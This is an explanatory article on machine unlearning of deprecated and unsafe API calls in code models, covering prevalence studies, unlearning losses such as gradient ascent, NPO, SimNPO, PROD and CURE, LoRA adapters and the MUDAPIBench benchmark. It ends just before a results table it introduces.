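# Machine unlearning of deprecated and unsafe API calls in code models, and how to audit it before release

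## Deprecated and unsafe API calls, and what it means to remove them

Code models are language models that write program code. Their training data consists of huge collections of source files, mostly from public repositories, and much of that code is years old. The models reproduce what is in it, including deprecated calls, which a library's maintainers have since told people to stop using, and some unsafe calls, which open security holes. Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing chosen knowledge or behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers have studied it mostly for privacy and copyright, to remove personal data or protected text. Its use on outdated library calls is recent, and nearly all the direct tests so far cover small open models and Python libraries.

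### How maintainers retire an API

Here, an application programming interface (API) is a function, class or method that a software library offers to other programs. One example is torch.svd in PyTorch, a popular deep-learning library for Python. It computes the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix A into a product U S Vᴴ and has uses including data compression and least-squares fitting. PyTorch's maintainers have deprecated torch.svd in favour of torch.linalg.svd and intend to remove it in a future release, as Lin, Yu and colleagues note in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025).

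Deprecating an API means advising developers not to use it, usually while naming a replacement, but leaving it in place for now. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how applications cope when AI providers withdraw a model, describes the usual practice in ordinary software libraries: maintainers mark the old element, its users get warnings when they compile or run their code, and the element normally stays callable for one or more releases.

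A call that still runs may be long out of date. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, followed 830 deprecated APIs from 33 libraries and tested an unchanged old call against successive releases up to August 2025. The old call still ran after the deprecation was announced in 68.6% of cases, which leaves almost a third with little or no grace period. By the end of the study, 753 of the 830 had either disappeared from their place in the library's source code or stopped working. Those two events often fell in different releases. For example, SciPy's maintainers removed one function from its file in version 1.8.0 but left a redirect, so old programs kept running.

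Replacing a deprecated call sometimes requires more than changing its name. For example, torch.svd returns V, while torch.linalg.svd returns its conjugate transpose Vᴴ, and the two have different defaults for the shape of the output. If only the name is changed, the program can run without an error and compute the wrong result.

### Deprecated calls and unsafe calls

torch.svd is merely old. Nobody can attack a program through it. An unsafe API call is one that creates a security weakness in the context where a program uses it, and plenty of those are fully current. Python's standard pickle module, for example, saves objects to a file and loads them back. A pickle file can contain instructions to run arbitrary functions on loading, so a program that calls pickle.load on a file from a stranger is running the stranger's code. The same call on a file that the program wrote itself a minute ago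 is fine. Python's maintainers warn about this in the documentation, but they have not deprecated the function.

Some calls are both deprecated and unsafe. Python's tempfile.mktemp returns a file name that is unused at that moment, but another process can create a file with that name before the program opens it. The maintainers deprecated mktemp many years ago in favour of tempfile.mkstemp, which picks the name and creates the file in one step.

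Deprecated calls and unsafe calls require different unlearning targets. For a deprecated call such as torch.svd, the target is the name, and a script can count how often a model writes it. The danger of an unsafe call such as pickle.load depends on where the data came from, so a model that never wrote pickle.load again would also stop using it where it is safe.

### How often older models wrote deprecated calls

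Most later work builds on a prevalence study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). They used the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries (NumPy, Pandas, scikit-learn, SciPy, seaborn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers) to compile 145 mappings, each pairing a deprecated API with its replacement. They then searched public repositories for functions that used either one, and found 9,022 with the old API and 19,103 with the new one. They cut each function off just before the call, which produced 28,125 prompts, and had seven models complete them. A prompt is an outdated context if the original function used the old API, and an up-to-date context if it used the replacement.

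The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. Wang and colleagues report D/(D+R), where D is the number of completions that contain the deprecated API and R is the number that contain the replacement. If N is the number of all completions, the deprecated-API rate D/N is a more natural measure and the most useful one for judging unlearning, with R/N as the replacement rate. The last column of the table converts their overall figures by multiplication.

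| Model | Completions with either API, % | D/(D+R), outdated contexts, % | D/(D+R), up-to-date contexts, % | D/(D+R), all, % | D/N, all, % (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 11.0 | 77.7 | 9.0 | 24.9 | 2.7 |
| CodeGen 2B | 18.8 | 89.6 | 11.3 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
| CodeGen 6B | 22.7 | 90.0 | 11.1 | 34.2 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 11.0 | 69.7 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 3.0 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 9.3 | 79.4 | 17.0 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
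| CodeLlama 7B | 23.4 | 86.9 | 12.1 | 34.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2 | 85.7 | 17.8 | 37.4 | 4.9 |

In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 wrote either the deprecated API or its replacement in 13.2% of completions. The deprecated API appeared in 37.4% of those, or about one in twenty of all completions. The other 86.8% contained neither API, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether that code would have done the job some other way. Lin and colleagues incorrectly cite the 37.4% as the share of GPT-3.5's API predictions that were deprecated, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same mistake, giving it as a share of the API calls the model generated.

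The rate at which models used the old API varied far more between contexts than between models. They used it 70–90% of the time after old code and 9–18% of the time after new code. The overall rate of 25–38% therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts, which had roughly one outdated context for every two up-to-date ones. With only outdated contexts, GPT-3.5's rate would have been 86%.

The deprecated share also varied by library. It was about 50–70% for PyTorch and 30–50% for SciPy, and mostly below 20% for NumPy and scikit-learn. Some of these figures are based on very few mappings. The 145 mappings include only three for NumPy, three for seaborn and four for SciPy, compared with 57 for TensorFlow.

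### Why the models do it

Old code is common in training data because developers rarely go back and fix it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated API usages. *When the Model Retires* cites a study of Java in which developers largely ignored deprecation warnings. The training sets of CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 are not public, so outsiders can't count the torch.svd calls in them. The 9,022 old functions from public repositories are a proxy for what those sets probably contain.

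A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, which Liu and colleagues list as February 2023 for DeepSeek-Coder, September 2023 for StarCoder2 and February 2024 for Qwen2.5-Coder. If maintainers deprecate an API after that date, the training data has no record of the change. But the cutoff only partly explains why models use deprecated APIs. PyTorch's maintainers deprecated torch.lstsq, a least-squares solver, in June 2021, well before all three cutoffs. A later cutoff adds new code to the training data but doesn't remove the old code.

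The prompt does the rest. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the score of a whole API name given a prompt is the sum

log P(name | prompt) = Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt, token₁ … tokenᵢ₋₁).

Wang and colleagues computed this for both members of each pair in the six open models. The old name scored significantly higher in outdated contexts, and the new one did in up-to-date contexts. They also compared the variable and function names in the two kinds of context and found an average overlap of only 0.266 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model has plenty of cues about whether the code it is continuing is outdated. It has few cues when the contexts look alike, which tends to happen when a library simply moves functions between packages, as PyTorch did when it moved many linear-algebra functions from torch to torch.linalg. The pattern across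 libraries is loose, since seaborn has the least overlap and still reached 20–60%.

Telling the model about an API change helps only partly. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, on 270 API changes made in Python libraries after December 2023. With each change described in the prompt, the models adopted it in 74.64% of cases on average. In 16.4% of the failures, they simply used the old API.

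### What is known about 2025 and 2026 models

There seems to be no published deprecated-API rate for current frontier models on prompts like those of the ICSE study. The nearest evidence comes from *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It separates stable APIs, which are the same in every version, from evolving ones, which maintainers added, changed or withdrew. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5–10 points lower on the evolving APIs than on the stable ones. Stating the library version in the prompt did not improve scores, but a description of the function raised them by 10–20 points.

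That measures confusion about versions in general, and the same benchmark is rather reassuring about deprecated calls in particular. When the models had to choose an API, they almost never picked one that existed only in another version. They made that kind of error in the parameters. When they had to recall a full signature, 6–14% of the predicted parameters belonged to another version. But the benchmark counts a deprecated function as existing if it still appears in the documentation, so a model could use torch.svd repeatedly in a PyTorch version that documents it without committing an error of this type. The tests also excluded tools and extended reasoning. In a side test with reasoning switched on, scores rose, but the gap between stable and evolving APIs kept widening towards newer releases.

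The problem looks worse in libraries that change quickly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 Python files that models including Mistral and DeepSeek had written for frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen, which programmers use to build applications around language models. Seventeen files had a deprecated import. This probably undercounts outdated code, because 81 files had an import path that does not match the library's current layout, and some such paths were correct in earlier releases. When asked for a small LangChain program, GPT-5.2 produced three imports that fail on the current version. The 17% and 81% are shares of files, from libraries chosen because they change so fast, so they are not comparable with the percentages in the table.

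A 2026 study by Liu and colleagues gives a better estimate for the models on which unlearning has been tested. They collected 65,596 functions that used the up-to-date API and sampled five completions per prompt from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model. For 6,055 of the prompts, about 9%, at least one of the five completions contained the deprecated API.

### What unlearning sets out to do

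Suppose a developer has trained a model on data D and wants to remove the influence of a part F. The clean solution is to train a new model on D without F. This model cannot have learned anything from F, so theorists use it as the ideal. Unlearning succeeds completely if nobody can tell the unlearned model from the retrained one.

For code models this ideal is mostly out of reach. Anyone who downloads an open model without its training data cannot remove F from D. Where the data are available, as with StarCoder2, a full training run requires processing more than three trillion tokens, and it would have to be repeated as maintainers deprecate more APIs. Wang and colleagues dismiss cleaning the training data as impractical for that reason. It is also unclear what F should contain. Dropping every file that mentions torch.svd would also remove the good code around the call and the migration guides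 that explain how to replace it.

In practice, researchers work with examples of the behaviour. The forget set holds examples whose influence or behaviour unlearning should remove, and the retain set holds examples that help preserve the model's other behaviour. Liu and colleagues build both sets from the model's own output. If the original model wrote the deprecated API at least once in five tries at a prompt, the deprecated completion can go into the forget set. The retain set gets a completion that uses the most frequent of the non-deprecated APIs. They exclude half of the prompts from unlearning and use them to test whether the effect extends to the same APIs in other code.

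None of this is the original training data, so the operation differs from erasing F, and so does its formal goal. Given a prompt x, unlearning lowers P(y_d | x), the probability of a completion y_d that contains the deprecated call. Model editing, the approach Lin and colleagues take, instead raises P(y | x), the probability of a completion y that contains the replacement. Liu and colleagues argue for lowering the old call with an example in which a half-written function has to check whether an object is close to its goal. Of five completions, one contained the deprecated torch.norm, one contained its replacement torch.linalg.norm, and three used other functions such as torch.abs or torch.isclose. Several of these are sensible, and pushing the model towards torch.linalg.norm would make the other sensible completions less likely. The argument is weaker for torch.svd, because PyTorch has one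 obvious alternative for computing a singular value decomposition.

### Three claims a developer could make

"This model no longer uses torch.svd" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the unlearned model writes the call less often than the original model on ordinary prompts. Comparing how often the two models use deprecated APIs on held-out contexts is enough to test this.

A robustness claim is the stronger claim that the model still avoids the call when the wording of the prompt or the surrounding code changes, and after the ordinary fine-tuning a customer might do on its own repositories. In the table, CodeLlama's deprecated share rose from 12% to 87% when only the context changed, so testing only on modern code, the easier case, could mislead a developer.

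A deletion claim says that the model's weights no longer contain knowledge of the API. Testing it requires a comparison, because a model that never saw PyTorch's torch.svd might still guess the name from NumPy's numpy.linalg.svd. Deletion therefore means that the knowledge is no easier to recover from the unlearned model than from a never-trained control, a comparison model that never saw the API. Suppression means that the unlearned model has stopped writing the call under the tested conditions, but the knowledge is still easier to recover than from the control.

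Deleting an API call from a model's weights does not guarantee that the model will never produce it. A model with no trace of torch.svd in its weights can still copy the name from a prompt that contains it three times, or learn the call again from a customer's old repositories. A model that suppresses the call without deleting it might be less likely to produce it in these situations.

### Reasons to keep the knowledge

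Many developers should not want a model's knowledge of deprecated APIs deleted, because old code has to be migrated and code models are an obvious tool for it. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026) tests a model on 156 such migrations, using a prompt whose first step is to identify the deprecated method in the code. The prompt also supplies the method's name and recommended replacement, so a model could manage with less knowledge of its own if someone else keeps a list of deprecated methods and their replacements. When a programmer pastes in a file and asks what is out of date without supplying this information, the model has to rely on its own knowledge.

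Old calls are also sometimes the correct ones. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 dependency files from public Python projects and found that many pin library versions well behind the latest release. In a project pinned to a PyTorch version that predates torch.linalg.svd, torch.svd is the correct call and torch.linalg.svd crashes. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark of version-specific Python tasks, includes a similar case in which the solution may use torch.special.i0 only if the installed PyTorch has the torch.special module, and must otherwise use SciPy.

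A model should still be able to recognize unsafe calls that nobody would want it to write, and the case for this is even stronger than for deprecated calls. A model that reviews other people's code is of little use if it cannot spot `tempfile.mktemp` or a `pickle.load` on a file received over the network.

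## How unlearning methods lower the probability of an API call

To get the probability of each possible next token, a code model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next in the training file. For a prompt x and a completion y, the loss is the log-probability of the completion with its sign reversed,

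L(y | x) = −log P(y | x),

and an optimiser repeatedly moves the weights θ a small step against its gradient, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is the step size. A model that often writes torch.svd has a low loss on completions that contain it. The unlearning methods in this section all continue training from there with a different loss, which makes those completions less likely.

A single token position is enough to compare the unlearning methods. Suppose a model has just written `torch.` and gives `svd` a probability of 0.50, `linalg` 0.30, `matmul` 0.15 and everything else 0.05. These numbers are invented, and the calculations treat "everything else" as one token. The calculations also change the logits directly, while a real update changes the weights, which shifts the logits at this position and many others.

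### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is training with the sign reversed. It minimises

L_GA = log P(y_d | x),

averaged over the forget set, where y_d is a completion that contains the deprecated call. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to a logit is pᵢ − 1 for the token in the completion and pᵢ for every other token. Ascent adds this gradient instead of subtracting it. With a step of size 1, the logit of svd changes by 0.50 − 1 = −0.50, while linalg gains 0.30, matmul 0.15 and the rest 0.05. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of its change and rescaling gives about 0.32, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.06.

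The tokens that were already likely gain the most, and repeated steps exaggerate this. After five steps, the probability of svd is 0.002 and that of linalg is 0.93, while matmul, a valid function, has dropped to 0.06. In this example, linalg is the start of the right replacement, but elsewhere in a program the second most likely token may be a line break. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, applied gradient ascent and three other methods to CodeLlama-7B to remove copyrighted files. The damaged models often produced strings of line breaks or other frequent tokens, and code with broken syntax.

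This loss never makes the updates stop, because the logarithm of P(y_d | x) falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. The gradient on the logit of svd has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.5 at the start and approaches 1 as the token disappears, so gradient ascent pushes hardest once the model has already stopped writing the call.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They prove for a simple model, logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples, that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting values by a distance proportional to the number of steps. They also ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat with TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget biographies of invented authors. For a few steps the model came to resemble one retrained without those biographies, but then both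 the resemblance and the model's other abilities declined. Stopping early helps, but on the smallest forget set the best stopping point was the sixth step, and they found no pattern that would predict it for another set.

### Adding a retain set

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = log P(y_d | x) − λ log P(y_r | x_r).

Here x_r is a prompt, y_r is a completion of it worth keeping, and λ is the weight of the second term. Training raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

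The effect of this after "torch." depends on where the retain examples come from. Examples from unrelated code help preserve the model's behavior on that code but have only an indirect effect here. Liu and colleagues instead use a completion of the same prompt. Suppose that completion has linalg after "torch." and λ is 1. Ascent then contributes pᵢ − 1 for svd and pᵢ for every other token, while descent contributes 1 − pᵢ for linalg and −pᵢ for every other token. The pᵢ terms cancel, so the logit of svd falls by 1, that of linalg rises by 1, and the others don't change. The probabilities become 0.15, 0.68, 0.13 and 0.04.

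Like editing, gradient difference with Liu and colleagues' retain set trains the model towards a specific completion, though not necessarily one that uses the official replacement. This somewhat weakens their distinction between unlearning and editing.

The forget term has no lower bound, whatever the value of λ, so a long enough run can still damage the model. The two terms also often pull the same weights in opposite directions. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes several remedies, such as rescaling the two gradients to equal length before combining them, or running a separate optimiser for each so that the momentum of one doesn't carry over into the other.

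The KL constraint replaces the retain completion with a comparison to the original model:

L_KL = log P(y_d | x) + λ Σₜ D(p(· | x_r, y_r,<t) ‖ p_ref(· | x_r, y_r,<t)),

where y_r,<t is the part of the retain completion before position t, p_ref is the original model's distribution and D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. Gradient difference rewards one token at each position of the retain completion. The KL term preserves the whole distribution there, including the model's second and third choices.

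The formula has two weaknesses. First, the two models are identical before the first update, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. The KL term therefore has no effect on the first step, which is plain gradient ascent. Second, the forget and retain examples may share a prompt, as they do in Liu and colleagues' data. If the KL term then covers the position after "torch.", it pulls the model back towards a distribution in which svd has a probability of 0.50. This could be one reason why the KL method suppressed deprecated calls less than plain ascent in their tests.

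### Training on a different answer

Random-label fine-tuning doesn't reverse anything. It is ordinary training with wrong answers:

L_RL = −log P(ỹ | x),

where ỹ is an unrelated completion picked at random. This loss can't fall below zero, so it avoids the runaway of gradient ascent. Suppose the random label at the example position is matmul. One step gives svd 0.33, linalg 0.24, matmul 0.38 and the rest 0.05. The deprecated token falls about as far as under gradient ascent, but the replacement falls too, because raising one token takes probability from all the others.

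Ren and colleagues describe a gentler version that uses plausible wrong answers, such as a different name in response to a question about a person. The model then responds as if it had never learned the fact. In a half-written function, however, an unrelated completion is bad code, so training on it teaches the model to write bad code.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from a different field. Developers use it to fit chat models to human preferences, with pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Its loss is

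L_DPO = −(1/β) log σ(β log[P(y_w | x)/P_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[P(y_d | x)/P_ref(y_d | x)]),

where y_w is the preferred answer, P_ref is the probability under the original model, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function, and β controls how quickly the loss flattens as the two answers move apart. For unlearning, researchers take the deprecated completion as the rejected answer and "I don't know" as the preferred one.

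"I don't know" is a sensible reply to a question about an author, but it is a syntax error in the middle of a Python function. Zhang and colleagues found that chat models trained to reply this way also professed ignorance on common-sense questions. Jiang and colleagues saw refusals to write code among the failures.

On code, the loss can also fall without making the deprecated call less likely, because it depends only on ratios to the original model. Suppose the original model gives "I don't know" a probability of one in a trillion at some point in a function, and training raises that to one in a billion. With β = 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.001 and the gradient almost vanishes. The model still almost never writes the sentence, and the probability of svd can remain at 0.50. This may help explain why DPO removed comparatively few deprecated calls in Liu and colleagues' tests.

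### NPO and its brake

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the rejected answer from DPO and drops the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues define it as

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + [P(y_d | x)/P_ref(y_d | x)]^β).

As the deprecated completion becomes less likely, this loss approaches zero and can go no lower. Its gradient is the gradient of L_GA multiplied by a weight:

w = 2P^β / (P^β + P_ref^β).

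Each example therefore pushes the model in the same direction as under gradient ascent, but with less force as its completion becomes less likely. At β = 1, the weight is 2P/(P + P_ref). Before unlearning, P equals P_ref, so the weight is 1 and the first step is again the same as in gradient ascent. Once the completion is a tenth as likely as it was, the weight is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. In the same logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting parameters grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

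How strong the brake is depends heavily on β. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

| P/P_ref | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 1/10 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 1/100 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

Jiang and colleagues ran NPO at β = 0.1, and Liu and colleagues ran it at β = 1. Once a completion has become a hundred times less likely, NPO's gradient is still 77% as large as gradient ascent's at β = 0.1, but only 2% as large at β = 1. The two settings are almost different methods, so a comparison of NPO results between the papers has to account for the difference in β.

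P is also the probability of the whole completion, the product of its token probabilities. If each of 20 tokens becomes 11% less likely, the completion becomes about ten times less likely and the weight at β = 1 drops to 0.18, but the probability of svd has only fallen from 0.50 to about 0.45. Real updates won't spread so evenly, but on long completions NPO can shrink its updates well before the call becomes rare. Liu and colleagues did find that NPO left more deprecated calls than gradient ascent.

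### SimNPO

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trace NPO's problems to its use of the original model as a reference. NPO reduces the weight on each example according to the relative fall in its probability, whatever the starting point. After a tenfold fall, a completion that started at 0.9 and one that started at 0.01 both have a weight of 0.18, although the first still has a probability of 0.09 and the second only 0.001. The more strongly memorised completion therefore doesn't get the extra unlearning it needs. In the early steps, all weights are close to 1, so NPO acts like gradient ascent and can do much of its damage then. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, they also found that NPO worked worse on shorter answers. It scored 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half, on a scale where 1 means that a statistical test can't tell the unlearned model from a retrained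 one.

Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model and divides by |y_d|, the number of tokens in the completion:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y_d|) log P(y_d | x) − γ).

The margin γ makes the target stricter, and they normally leave it at zero. If g is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the completion, P^(1/|y_d|), the weight relative to gradient ascent becomes

w′ = (1/|y_d|) · 2g^β / (1 + g^β).

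SimNPO gives short completions more weight, and its second factor, which slows the updates, depends on how likely a typical token is now. For the same 20-token completion at β = 1, when g falls from 0.50 to about 0.45, this factor falls only from 0.67 to 0.62, whereas the NPO weight fell from 1 to 0.18. SimNPO therefore keeps lowering the completion's probability for much longer. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that SimNPO was among the strongest suppressors and among the methods with the most side effects.

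A low β nearly removes this brake too. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (Tran, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses SimNPO at β = 0.1, where the second factor is still 0.77 when a typical token's probability is only 0.01. As β approaches 0, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each example's loss divided by its length.

### PROD

All the losses so far score the deprecated completion or some other answer. PROD, which Jiang and colleagues designed for code, specifies the whole distribution the model should have once the unwanted token is removed. In the version they published in March 2026, they summarise the method as setting the probability of the prohibited tokens to zero and renormalising the rest, which gives 0, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in the example. They train on a slightly different target, built as follows.

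1. They run the original model on the prompt and the deprecated completion, and record its distribution at each token they want to remove.
2. They set the logit of that token to minus infinity and apply the softmax again. This is the step that gives 0, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.
3. They rank the remaining tokens, keep the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8, and remove the others. Here linalg alone has 0.60, and with matmul the total is 0.90, so these two stay and everything else goes.
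4. They rescale once more. The final target p_T is 0 for svd, 0.67 for linalg, 0.33 for matmul and 0 for the rest.

The model then trains on the cross-entropy between this target and its own output:

L_PROD = −Σₜ Σᵢ p_T(i | x, y_d,<t) log p(i | x, y_d,<t).

Step 3 prunes unlikely tokens because rescaling inflates their probabilities. With svd at 0.50, rescaling doubles the probability of each remaining token. If svd had been at 0.99, it would have multiplied those probabilities by 100, even for tokens that make no sense after "torch.". Pruning also removes sensible but rare choices from the target. In Liu and colleagues' goal-checking function, torch.isclose could be among the discarded tokens.

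A first step towards the target gives probabilities of 0.31, 0.45, 0.19 and 0.05, almost the same as gradient ascent. The two methods differ over later steps because the gradient on each logit here is pᵢ − p_T(i), which shrinks to zero as the model approaches the target. The probability of matmul therefore ends up at 0.33 instead of vanishing.

Jiang and colleagues keep training stable in two ways. They compute the target once, from the original model, because a target that changed along with the model tended to make the output collapse into the most frequent token. They also set the parameter α to 0 by default. A positive α can push the target for the unwanted token below zero, which reintroduces some gradient ascent, and positive values made the model collapse in their tests.

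Liu and colleagues describe PROD as removing the highest-probability token, but Jiang and colleagues' original formulas remove the token that appears in the deprecated completion, whatever its rank. For example, if the deprecated completion used svd but linalg had the highest probability and svd the second highest, the original method would still remove svd.

### CURE

PROD redistributes the probability of svd according to what the model already preferred, and the official replacement may not be high on that list. Tran and colleagues found that both PROD and SimNPO left many completions with neither the old API nor the new one. Their method, CURE, adds a term that favours the replacement:

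L_CURE = L_unl + λ L_ctr, with L_ctr = −log σ(m(y⁺) − m(y_d)).

L_unl is the loss of either SimNPO or PROD, y⁺ is a completion that uses the replacement, m(y) is the average log-probability per token of a completion, and λ is 1. The contrastive term L_ctr depends on the gap in m(y) between the two completions, and its gradient shrinks once the replacement is clearly more likely. If each completion in the example is treated as a single token, the gradient's strength is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.30) = 0.625. The term lowers the logit of svd and raises the logit of linalg by this amount. When linalg is ten times as likely as svd, the strength falls to 0.09.

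The table below shows the example position after one step of size 1 under each update. It omits NPO and the KL method because their first step is the same as for gradient ascent.

| | svd | linalg | matmul | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Gradient difference, retaining linalg | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
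| Random label matmul | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| PROD | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| CURE, contrastive term only | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| PROD's final target | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

CURE needs a good y⁺ for each example, and some are hard to get. When the model used the old API in a modern context, Tran and colleagues use the human programmer's code as y⁺. For old contexts, they instruct another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to replace the API and leave the surrounding code unchanged. This is risky for calls like torch.svd, whose replacement returns something different. If Gemini changes only the name, CURE trains the model to prefer code that computes the wrong result.

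### Shared tokens and harmless tokens

One difficulty for all of these methods on code is that the old and new calls share most of their tokens. `torch.svd(A)` and `torch.linalg.svd(A)` share `torch`, the dot, `svd`, the brackets and the argument. Suppose the prompt ends just before `torch`, which has a probability of 0.8, and `linalg` has a probability of 0.30 after `torch.`. The model then starts to write `torch.linalg` with a probability of 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. If the loss covers the whole completion, unlearning might halve the probability of `torch` while raising that of `linalg` after `torch.` to 0.43. The probability of `torch.linalg` would then fall to 0.4 × 0.43 = 0.17. PROD would do worse here if the developer included `torch` in the part to forget, because its target probability for that token would be zero.

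It matters exactly where the forgotten part of an API call begins. For torch.svd, it should begin just after the dot. The names tempfile.mktemp and tempfile.mkstemp, its replacement, diverge after "mk", and whether that falls on a boundary between tokens depends on the model's tokeniser. Even when the forgotten part begins in the right place, lowering the probability of svd after "torch." may also lower it after "torch.linalg.", because the model computes both with many of the same weights.

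The second difficulty is that most of a completion is harmless. A deprecated call might sit in a 40-token completion along with variable names, brackets and a return statement, and a loss over the whole completion penalises all of it. Ren and colleagues make this criticism of gradient ascent on ordinary text, where it also penalises phrases such as "was born in". In code, gradient ascent initially pushes hardest on the variable names the programmer chose, because the push on each token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. An opening bracket with a probability of 0.98 gets a push of 0.02, svd gets 0.50, and a variable name with a probability of 0.05 gets 0.95.

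The obvious remedy is to compute the forget loss only on the tokens to be forgotten. Ren and colleagues describe work on ordinary text in which a trained detector scores each token and gradient ascent is applied only to the highest-scoring ones. This should be easier for API calls, since a script can locate the name. Jiang and colleagues restrict their loss to the part of each example that the model should forget. CURE's contrastive term gives the other tokens some protection in a different way. If y⁺ and y_d differ only in the call, the variable names appear in both, and their contributions have opposite signs and largely cancel. SimNPO's length normalisation doesn't help, because it weakens the push on svd and on every other token by the same factor.

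### LoRA adapters

Any of these losses can update all of a model's weights, but that takes a lot of memory. Liu and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for all eight methods they test. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, next to it. For an input h, the layer then computes

W h + s · B A h.

The rank r is the number of rows of A and columns of B, and s scales the correction. Liu and colleagues use r = 16 and s = 2, and attach adapters to all the attention and feed-forward projections in the model. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, this means training 65,536 numbers, or 1.6% of the about 4.2 million in the full matrix. Adapters also help with DPO, NPO and the KL constraint, which all need the original model for comparison, because switching the adapter off restores that model.

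The same property is a problem at release, because a developer can distribute the adapter as a small separate file to be loaded on top of the base weights. A user who doesn't load it gets the original model, which is as likely to call torch.svd as it was before unlearning. This can happen by accident if a deployment script leaves out the file. Ren and colleagues conclude that LoRA can't truly erase knowledge, whatever loss function is used, because the base model stays frozen.

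That is clearly right for a separate adapter. A developer can also merge the adapter by computing W + s · B A once and distributing only the result. Users then receive changed weights and have no adapter file to leave out. Only tests can show whether the merged weights still contain the knowledge. If the developer has also published the adapter, anyone can subtract s · B A and recover the original weights, up to rounding.

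## How far deprecated calls fall in direct tests

Three research groups have applied these methods to deprecated Python APIs. Liu and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing eight unlearning methods and one editing method on three models. Tran and colleagues compared CURE with PROD and SimNPO on four models, and Jiang and colleagues compared PROD with four older methods. The tested models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest have about 7 billion parameters.

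### The MUDAPIBench benchmark

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, MUDAPIBench, uses Wang and colleagues' 145 API pairs. It keeps a prompt only if at least one of the original model's five completions contained the deprecated API. They sampled the completions at temperature 0.8. Temperature sets how random the output is, and at 0.8 the five completions usually differ because the model doesn't always pick the most likely token, as it would at 0.

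Each model therefore has its own set of prompts. The filter left 6,055 prompts for Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion parameters), 4,205 for StarCoder2 (3 billion) and 5,146 for DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion). Each set covers between 76 and 81 of the 145 pairs. About half of the prompts for each pair went into the forget set, and the rest became held-out contexts.

After unlearning, Liu and colleagues measured five things:

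- The deprecated-API rate and the replacement rate, averaged over five new completions per prompt.
- Textual similarity to a reference completion with the old call and to another with the new one. They use edit similarity, which falls with the number of characters one would have to change, and two standard measures of overlapping wording, BLEU and ROUGE-L.
- Other API match recall (OAMR), which covers APIs that are neither the deprecated one nor its official replacement. If O₀ is the set of such APIs in the original model's five completions of a prompt, and Oᵤ is the same set for the unlearned model, OAMR is |O₀ ∩ Oᵤ| / |O₀|.
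- Specificity, the similarity between the two models' completions of unrelated prompts. For each forget prompt, they picked the five most similar code contexts from a pool of 100,000 Python files, excluding any that contained either API.
- The share of problems solved at the first attempt on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests.

### Results for the eight methods

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder. The similarity column measures edit similarity on unrelated prompts, where 100 means identical text. The last row shows results for the editing method.

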